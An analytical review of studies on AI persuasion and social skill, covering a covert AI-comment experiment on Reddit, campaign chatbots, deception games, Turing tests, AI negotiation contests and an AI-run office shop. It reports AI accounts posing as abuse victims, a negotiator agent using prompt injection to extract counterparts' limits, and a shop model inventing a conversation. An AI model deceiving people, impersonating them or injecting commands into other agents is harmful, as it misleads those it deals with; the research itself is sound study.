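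The 2026 contests don't test this prediction. A persuadee loses nothing by changing an answer about the monarchy. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs something, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give £20 to charity, something many people do willingly. The human persuaders also worked alone and had no tools during the conversation. If throughput was the main cause of the gap, a team with a searchable file of prepared facts might have closed much of it.

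The contests give less support to the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI moved policy opinions 50% further than the debaters did, so trained people were clearly not near the limit of what a conversation could achieve. Speed may explain the whole difference, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider it irrelevant in most areas. When the AI had to write at the coached debaters' pace, it did no better than they did, as one would expect if experts are close to the limit for a given amount of text. Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that they didn't know how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, and slow typing could count as another. But an allowance large enough to cover the 50% gap would make the prediction much less reassuring, because people who want to persuade with AI have no reason to slow it down.

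Critics have declared the prediction wrong on weaker grounds. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) cites the debates in which GPT-4, given personal facts, did better than human opponents. Those opponents were amateurs, and nobody was asked to act. The post also mentions suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, and a man who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. The people in these cases did act against their own interest, but there is no comparison with what a trained person could have brought about, and it is hard to establish how much the chatbots contributed.

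The facts that won the policy contests might be of little use for such purposes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Accurate reasons rarely favour acting against one's own interest, so a persuader who wanted someone to do that would usually have to deceive them or rely on trust built up over time. The policy contests didn't measure the ability to deceive or to build trust over time, and their conversations lasted only about 15 minutes.

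Linch takes persuasion to include deception, building relationships and influencing whole populations, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional. Linch bases this estimate more on how little AI persuasion is visible in the world than on experiments that Linch considers contrived. Tadepalli also finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the world. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and better evidence on harmful persuasion will be hard to get. Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction directly would mean trying to talk people into doing something that is really against their interests, and few ethics boards would approve that.

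## Does the advantage hold when no one has been recruited to listen?

Everyone in the contests with debaters and fundraisers had agreed in advance to have a conversation. A campaign or a propagandist has to find listeners first, and the lead over experts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is of little use if nobody replies. Evidence about uninvited persuasion is scarcer and messier than evidence from paid volunteers. The most striking result comes from an experiment whose subjects did not know they were taking part.

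### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, using accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary members. The forum has almost four million users. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster awards it a delta, named after the symbol ∆. The researchers counted the deltas their comments won and described the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

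A model first screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, because the training data for some of the models ended then. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used only a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas in earlier threads.

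The system drafted 16 replies to each post. A judge model then chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The comment appeared after a random delay of 10 minutes to 3 hours. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers 478 because the researchers discarded every post that later disappeared from the forum.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
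|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The percentiles compare each condition with people who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. Experts are those who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began. Knowing who the listener was made hardly any difference, as in the larger studies of policy opinions.

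### How good was the comparison with people?

The experiment did not randomly assign any posts to human commenters. The 2.7% is the success rate of all direct replies to posters, including replies by people who were in a hurry or had no great wish to win a delta. People also chose which posts to answer, whereas the AI replied to whatever posts the software gave it. The percentiles are a fairer comparison because they include practised members of the forum, but those members still answered different posts and had no judge to pick the best of 16 drafts. The researchers did adjust for timing in case the AI benefited from replying early, and its lead remained.

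The missing posts are a more serious problem, since they make up 55% of the total. Posters who dislike the replies may be more likely to delete their posts, which would leave the more open-minded ones in the analysis. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 surviving posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the other 583 comments had changed anyone's mind, the success rate would be about 6.6%, more than twice the human figure. Deletions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

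A delta can also indicate very little change of view. In one thread the researchers use as an example, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gives a delta to a commenter who warns of resentment between departments. The poster thanks the commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, but does not give up the proposal. Nobody recruited these posters, but they had asked for counterarguments.

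The AI also lied about itself. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A comment has more authority when its writer seems to have lived through the matter under discussion. The researchers did not report how many comments used an invented identity or how those comments fared, so it is impossible to tell how many deltas were awarded for the arguments and how many for the claimed experience.

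Linch thinks the lies make the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. Linch also compares the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments in the style of the forum, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The much higher ranking on the live forum could mean that laboratory tests don't bring out all of a model's ability. But contractors' ratings and deltas measure different things, and a tournament and false biographies helped the Zurich system, so the difference in rank may have other causes.

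### Why did the model that copied winners do worst?

The researchers trained only the community-aligned model on comments that had succeeded on this forum, yet it won about half as many deltas as the other two conditions. If a persuader mainly needs to learn what this audience rewards, that model should have come first.

The condition that used a model trained on winning comments may have done worse for several reasons. It relied on GPT-4o alone, while the judge in the other conditions could choose among drafts from three models. Winning a delta also depends on the poster's mood and on luck, so plenty of winning comments are written in an ordinary way, and a model that imitates them learns to write that way too. The researchers meant the training to match the community's style and unwritten norms, but it may have removed some of the fluent, well-organised manner that GPT-4o already had. The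 difference could also be due to chance, because with about 160 posts in each condition, the gap between 9.0% and 16.8% is roughly two standard errors.

Whatever the cause, the poor performance is evidence only against an easier substitute for practice, because the model never received the results of its own comments.

The judge also complicates the result because it stood in for the audience, reading 16 drafts and picking the one most likely to persuade. That made the tournament a very small simulation. It did not change the writing models' parameters, so it was not training, but the result still came from a system that could try its arguments on an artificial reader before a real one saw them. The models that wrote the drafts had probably also read a good deal of the forum during pretraining. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content.

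### What happened to the study

The forum's moderators, who had not given permission for the experiment, told users about it in April 2025. The forum bans AI-generated comments. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, apologised for breaking that rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

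The university's ethics committee had approved the project. After the moderators complained, a university ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the project gave important insights. Reddit then threatened legal action, and by the end of the month the university said the findings would not be published, according to Asimov's Addendum's *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*. The full data have therefore never gone through review, and nobody outside the team can check the deletions or the invented identities. The experiment strongly suggests, but does not establish, that AI can persuade people who don't know they are part of a study, on a forum unusually favourable to persuasion.

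### Voters before a real election

Political campaigns face people with firmer loyalties and less interest in hearing the other side. The *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues, also in *Nature* in 2025, that tested chatbots under conditions closer to these, with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland before national elections. Scientific American reports that more than 2,000 adults in the United States rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates.

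The conversations changed some participants' preferences. Futurism puts the share at about one in 25. The Spokesman-Review quotes a Trump supporter who told the chatbot that Kamala Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy", and a voter leaning towards Harris who admitted that they should have been more open-minded about Trump. Saying this to a chatbot committed them to nothing, and the remarks don't show how either person would vote.

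A direct comparison found that language models had no advantage over political advertisements, although Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, reports two experiments with about 10,400 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a teacher in a three-minute video both argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The two did equally well at winning supporters, and the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

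The chatbots' instructions may account for the difference. Chen and colleagues based them on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, which recommend active listening, compassion and rapport through vulnerability. In a typical conversation, Claude wrote fewer than 300 words. According to Simon, Lin and colleagues found that relevant facts and evidence were what persuaded voters. The chatbots that beat champion debaters also relied on facts, and they could write 300 words in a single message. If the models' main strength is information, a chatbot that writes little and concentrates on empathy makes little use of it.

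The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiment had real loyalties, but they had also signed up for a study. Ethan Porter, who researches disinformation at George Washington University, told the Spokesman-Review that getting people to engage with such chatbots at all will be very hard outside an experiment.

### What does a listener cost?

Chen and colleagues tried to measure that difficulty. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

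To test the first step, the team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. Including five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If a conversation permanently converts 5% of people, as the five-week result suggests, each new supporter costs about $74. The team then offered people a dollar to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw this offer, 102 sent the chatbot a message, and only 73 sent a second. Recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay, was cheapest at about $48 per supporter, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

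Chatbots look cheap next to the $100 per supporter that Chen and colleagues give for video advertising, but the $100 depends heavily on one assumption. Twelve experts had estimated how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where people only half-watch it. Their median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often persuade hardly anyone and experts tend to be overconfident. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per supporter, far less than any of the chatbots. The team also assumed that the chatbots would keep 100% of their survey effect. We can't tell from these figures which method is cheaper, but they do show that fewer than one person in a hundred held even a minimal conversation with a political chatbot when offered money.

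### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

American campaigns tested the same question on a much larger scale in 2026. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted people it had identified as undecided and invited them to question a "virtual assistant". Wisconsin Public Radio gives the group's own figures in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026): more than 1.1 million people received the texts and more than 10,000 replied.

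NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports figures from a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns. He said that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per hundred texts. The response rate and the conversation count can both be true if the firm texts each voter several times, or if many replies are just requests to stop.

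Tadepalli cites a lower rate from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), which reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbots. The trade site TelcoNews published claims from companies that sell such a service, including a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts in one campaign.

| Attempt to start a conversation | Reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of $1 on Meta, 2025 | 8,253 people | 1.2% |
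| Wisconsin court election | Over 1.1 million people | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, first half of 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 0.8–1.2% per text |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not stated | 1.7% |
| Campaign in TelcoNews | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% |

These rates are low, but we can learn very little about AI from them. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. Human campaigners don't seem to do any better. The companies in TelcoNews said their best response rate, 4.77%, was nearly five times the industry standard, which puts the standard at about 1%.

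What happens after a voter replies would be better evidence of the AI's skill, but the campaigns provide only limited data on this. The campaign with 71,000 texts brought in 115 donations, or about one for every twelve replies. We can't judge whether that is good without a comparable group of voters who talked to human volunteers. The Wisconsin assistant is also a poor test of language models because, according to one of its makers, it differs from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and relies solely on material from the group that paid for it.

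Tadepalli looks for AI persuasion in the election results as well. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

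This argument has two weaknesses. First, AI-generated advertisements don't hold conversations, and the models' advantage in experiments comes mostly from conversation. In the large British study that Simon describes, talking to a model moved opinions 41 to 52% further than reading a static message did. Second, the chatbots that do hold conversations have so far reached too few people to visibly affect a result. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had had a full conversation and 5% of them had switched to Taylor, that would have added 500 votes, among more than a million people who got the text. Even a chatbot that converted one in five would have added only about 2,000. No poll could detect either number, so we would expect to see no effect even if the chatbot were very persuasive.

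### Who reads the propaganda?

Governments that run covert influence operations have fewer scruples than campaigns and don't need to disclose that they use AI. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and Tadepalli reports that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

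OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, over four months, and the researchers say that no user said they suspected an AI had written the comments. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen AI persuasion work on social media. Few would have noticed it, because successful covert persuasion would look like an ordinary person making a good point.

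The contrast between the two cases is still informative, because both used language models of roughly the same period behind false accounts. The accounts on r/changemyview answered people who had asked a question, and won deltas, while the influence operations mostly posted to people who had asked for nothing, and got no response. The operations may also have been worse at writing, since they had no tournament of drafts, but better writing makes no difference if nobody opens the post.

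### Is holding attention a separate skill?

Any campaign or intelligence agency can now buy an AI that, in studies, persuades people better than experts do. Tadepalli argues that if this ability carried over outside studies, somebody should be using it with visible success, and finds no sign of this. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments remove the hard part of the job. Participants volunteer their attention to a long, dense conversation, trust the AI by default, and probably don't feel strongly about the issue, or they would not have agreed to discuss it. If so, getting and holding attention is a separate skill that the studies don't test.

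Simon makes a similar case from the listener's side. Simon writes that being persuasive is the "easy" part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing an existing view is harder still. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones.

The claim about weakly held beliefs is the least secure part of this argument, because chatbots have also shifted the views of confident believers in conspiracy theories and election fraud. The claim about attention is much stronger, and a recent experiment supports it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified chatbot,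 and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate. The finding also goes against what Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, expected in an earlier paper, which was that chatbots would become more persuasive as users came to trust them over time.

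The two effects are not perfectly comparable. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect was presumably fresh when people answered, and effects of this kind fade over the following months. More importantly, the quiet chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the subject. Most people rarely bring up a particular economic policy with a chatbot, so a small effect could mean that it had few openings or that it used them badly. A skilled human persuader would steer the conversation to the policy by mentioning a news story or a friend's tax bill. The argument about attention depends on whether a model can do that without annoying its user, and this experiment did not let the chatbot try.

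### Lack of skill or lack of access?

The obvious reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that models reach few people because few people have deployed them, for reasons unrelated to how well they persuade. The texting company Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by mid-2026. Its competitors told NPR that clients prefer to keep quiet about using AI, and some progressive firms refuse to offer it because a bot might say something terrible in the candidate's voice. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message.

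Access could also grow without any campaign contacting voters. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions every week. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention and wants an answer about that candidate, which is much closer to Kalla's open conversation than to the quiet one. The persuader would be whoever controls the chatbot. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, warned in Futurism that AI companies could change people's minds in meaningful numbers if they "put a thumb on the scale".

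Linch relies on the lack of visible results, which is reasonable for judging how much influence AI has today but less so for judging its ability. Tadepalli's evidence mostly compares AI in the world with AI in a study, and people would do badly in that comparison too. The experts Chen and colleagues consulted expected a human-made advertisement to lose 86% of its effect outside the laboratory. Showing that models lack a skill that people have would require comparing the two under the same difficult conditions.

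Campaigns could run that comparison with tools they already own, by randomly assigning voters on one list to receive a first text written by either an AI or an experienced organiser. If the usual reply rate is 1%, about 43,000 voters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%, and the Wisconsin group texted 25 times that many people. Campaigns could then randomly assign the voters who reply to continue with either the AI or a trained volunteer, and have someone unconnected with the campaign survey both groups later. If the AI's opening lines did worse than the organiser's but its conversations did better, Tadepalli would be right that getting attention is a separate skill and that models lack it. If both openings got the same low response, the low reach would be due to the voters and not the AI. To answer the question for people who already use a chatbot, researchers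 could repeat Kalla's experiment but let the chatbot raise the subject itself, and record how often it does.

There is some reason to expect models to be weaker at openings, because pretraining gives them millions of conversations but few failed attempts to start one. They have almost nothing to learn from about ignored text messages or doors closed after a few words, except advice in sales manuals and the occasional marketing experiment. Models should therefore learn openings poorly from reading and well from trial and error. Openings are also unusually easy to practise on real people, because a voter either replies or doesn't, usually within a day, and a single state campaign can collect a million such results.

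## Can models deceive, negotiate and cope with longer dealings?

In the persuasion experiments, the model argued for an assigned conclusion and lost nothing if the other person argued back well. Other social tasks are more demanding. A bluffer has to hide a secret that others are trying to find out, a seller has to bargain with a buyer who wants a lower price, and a shopkeeper has to deal with the same customers again next week. If reading is enough to teach social skill in general, models should manage these tasks too without training on them, but they manage some far better than others.

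### Telling lies and spotting them

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls a model's output deceptive if it meets two conditions. The output must communicate the opposite of something the model could know from its training or its prompt, and a listener who trusted it and acted on it would bring the model closer to its goal. This definition excludes honest mistakes and avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. Claude met it when it talked quiz takers into wrong answers, which it did more often than human persuaders did.

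Language models acquired the ability to deceive fairly recently. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Hagendorff gave models short written scenarios in which it would be useful to mislead another character. GPT-4 could work out how to create a false belief, and earlier models could not. Step-by-step reasoning improved its results in the more complex scenarios. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a late version of GPT-3 failed even the simple ones. It is still unclear whether GPT-4 succeeded because it was larger, because it had memorised more text, or because of preference training.

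Such scenarios test whether a model can identify the lie that would work. Hidden-role games also require it to keep the lie going while other players question it. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia. Everyone talks and votes someone out by day, and the mafia eliminates a player by night. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games in which GPT-4o played all ten parts, two of them mafia, and chose when to speak. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, then read transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people recruited online, with the roles removed, and named two suspects in each game. The table shows how often at least one of the suspects was mafia, with the number of games in brackets.

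| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| Random guess | 38% | 40% |

The evidence is too thin to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models lied better than the people. The detector's overall success rate was 52% with the models and 59% with the people. These averages count the same game up to four times, and with about thirty games on each side, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

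The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six, and the model players sent almost four times as many messages. The models wrote about 29,500 words per game, compared with 430 for people. Nobody could read that much in a few rounds of two and a half minutes, and a player who wrote like this among humans would immediately attract suspicion. The models also never had to convince a human. Kao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that put people and models in the same games, but its players had to speak in turn, which may have favoured the models.

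*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 simulated games of *Among Us*, in which impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. The models playing impostors mostly gave vague answers instead of telling outright lies, and this gave them no consistent advantage. Much of the talk on both sides was instructions to other players, which the paper attributes to training on cooperative, instruction-like text. Models can evidently play a secret role without training on the game, but these results don't show the lead over people that models have in arguments.

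Who wins such a game also depends on how well the other players detect lies. In Hoodwinked, killers played by GPT-4 escaped more often than killers played by smaller models. GPT-4 may have lied better, or the smaller models listening to it may have been easy to fool. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) found that other models could deceive models of all abilities, and that the more capable ones were only slightly better at resisting. The Mafia detector identified both culprits in 13% of readings of the human games. Guessing would have achieved about 3%, so the detector had real skill, but it would be a poor defence for a model that handled money.

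### Passing for a person

A text predictor should be unusually good at one form of deception, pretending to be human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested this in 2025 with a three-party Turing test. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the model as the person half the time.

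The judges were students at the University of California San Diego and online workers from Prolific. Some versions of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, were told little more than that they were about to take part in a Turing test, while others were also given a persona. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reports the share of games in which the judge thought GPT-4.5 was the human.

| Judges | With the persona | Without the persona |
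|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 75.5% of 147 games | 42.1% of 76 games |
| Students | 69.2% of 107 games | 27.7% of 65 games |

Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real person, in 73% of games when it had the persona and in about 35% when it didn't, so without the persona they usually chose correctly.

GPT-4.5 was prompted to play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The prompt also told it not to try very hard to seem human or pretend to know much about the world. Models won the policy contests with almost the opposite habits, sending 300 words of facts at a time. GPT-4.5 could write like a bored teenager, but people had to tell it that this would be convincing. Its success therefore belongs partly to those who wrote the prompt, as it did when researchers supplied the best persuasion strategy.

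Earlier models did worse. According to *Who are you?* (2026), judges in a previous test by Jones and Bergen talked to one partner at a time. They took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a person in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. In another game, 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model playing a character. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a model.

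All these tests were short, and the judges were strangers. GPT-4.5 could invent a new teenage persona for each game and didn't have to stay consistent with earlier ones. Convincing the same judge every day for a month would be harder, and so would impersonating someone to their friends.

### Which negotiators do well?

A negotiator has to make the other side content enough to agree without giving away too much. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this trade-off in a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, followed each set of instructions, and every negotiator faced every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. In one task, they haggled over the price of a chair. The others, a tenancy and a job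 offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them.

The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Warm negotiators reached agreement more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the tasks with several issues, they also earned more points overall. But when negotiators reached a deal, warm ones got less out of it and dominant ones got more.

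An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. A warm negotiator that reaches a deal 80% of the time, for 50 points each, averages 40 points, while a tougher one that reaches a deal 60% of the time, for 60 points each, averages 36. Vaccaro and colleagues expected this from research on human negotiators. It's surprising that it also holds between two programs, which don't have feelings in the ordinary sense. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini learned from text written by people, who tend to respond to friendliness with concessions.

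Preparation also mattered, as the textbooks advise. The best all-round negotiator had instructions to reason through its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and its options before negotiating. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction.

The negotiator that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a tactic with no human equivalent. It put commands in its messages that the other models followed as if they came from their own users, which led them to reveal what they would be willing to offer. Whenever they proposed worse terms than those, it replied with "How am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction, which severely lowered its overall score.

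GPT-4o-mini was not trained for the competition, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, but the people who wrote its instructions did practise. They could run trial negotiations between their agents and revise the wording based on the results. Simulation contributed to the winning strategies even though the model learned nothing from it.

The competition also shows only which AI negotiators beat other AI negotiators. In a separate part, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their satisfaction ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of the AI counterparts. People and models therefore seem to rate similar treatment highly, but the ratings don't show which of them would get the better price.

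Models compare less well with people in bargaining than in the persuasion contests. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and several small OpenAI models bargained over a sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the midpoint of the possible prices was $230,000. The people opened near the midpoint and settled there. Several of the models revealed their lowest acceptable price early when selling, although their instructions forbade it. Two models drifted towards $225,000 whether buying or selling. That is an excellent price for a buyer, so the weakness was mainly in selling.

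Larger groups of bargainers gave a better overall result. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study in which groups of people and groups of models created about the same total gain. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. The study itself, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), adds that people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. It warns that matching totals don't make a model a substitute for a human negotiator, since the model may take different risks on its owner's behalf.

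Weak bargaining does not seem to come from poor understanding of the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some models what their counterpart valued. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often offered the other side what it wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the better-informed side often made the worse trades. Sellers were more accommodating than buyers, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers. The models knew what would appeal to the other side, as a persuader must, but they were bad at holding back concessions, which persuasion rarely requires.

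More capable models bargain better even without special instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of Claude bought and sold real possessions for 69 of the company's employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned employees either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one run Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

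The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They rated its deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers chose. Dominance helped in Vaccaro's competition, but entrants there had spent days refining their instructions, while these employees gave theirs in an interview of under ten minutes. The experiment had only 69 people, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

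### What happened when a model ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested how a model handles dealings that continue beyond a single negotiation. The company and its partner Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, though nobody had trained it to keep a shop. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and messaged customers on Slack. It had tools for keeping notes, because the full history of the business was too long for it to process at once.

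Claudius lost money, partly because customers persuaded it to hand out discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to argue their own prices down. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee had first asked for a cube as a joke. Claudius enthusiastically took up the idea, quoted prices without doing any research, and sold metal for less than it had paid.

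An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would abolish the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic counted learning and memory among Claudius's main difficulties. Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier, and promised to deliver goods in person while wearing a blue blazer.

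For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and also changed its tools and instructions. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item. It had software for tracking customers and orders, and it could take payment before buying. Its prompt made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to the institutional memory that checklists provide in a human company. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during this phase.

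A second model, acting as chief executive, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Clearer prompts did more than the executive to stop the unwise discounts, and it also helped that customers had grown tired of asking for them.

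Employees had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it, then confused naming the executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Both models were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until somebody told them that American law forbids such contracts. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked the system into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them test it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

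### Why is a good persuader so easy to persuade?

Resisting persuasion requires a much higher success rate than persuading does. A persuader that wins over one listener in five is very good, but a shopkeeper that gives in to one trick in fifty is in trouble, because customers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The reporters needed to find only one argument that worked and could then reuse it, so they did not have to be more persuasive than Claude on average.

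The customers also had the practice that Claudius lacked. They saw at once whether a trick had worked, told their colleagues about it and tried another. Claudius kept notes but, as the discount codes showed, did not reliably act on them. In a persuasion experiment, the model meets each listener once, and they have no shared history. Over weeks of dealings, a single concession becomes a precedent, people are annoyed when the model forgets a promise, and they adapt to how it behaves. Errors can also build on one another in ways that a ten-minute chat does not allow. Success in a persuasion experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can cope with longer dealings.

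Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant caused many of the problems by making it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. This would explain the discounts, and also the soft approach to refunds taken by the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model. The accommodating sellers in Cosentino's bargaining experiments behaved similarly.

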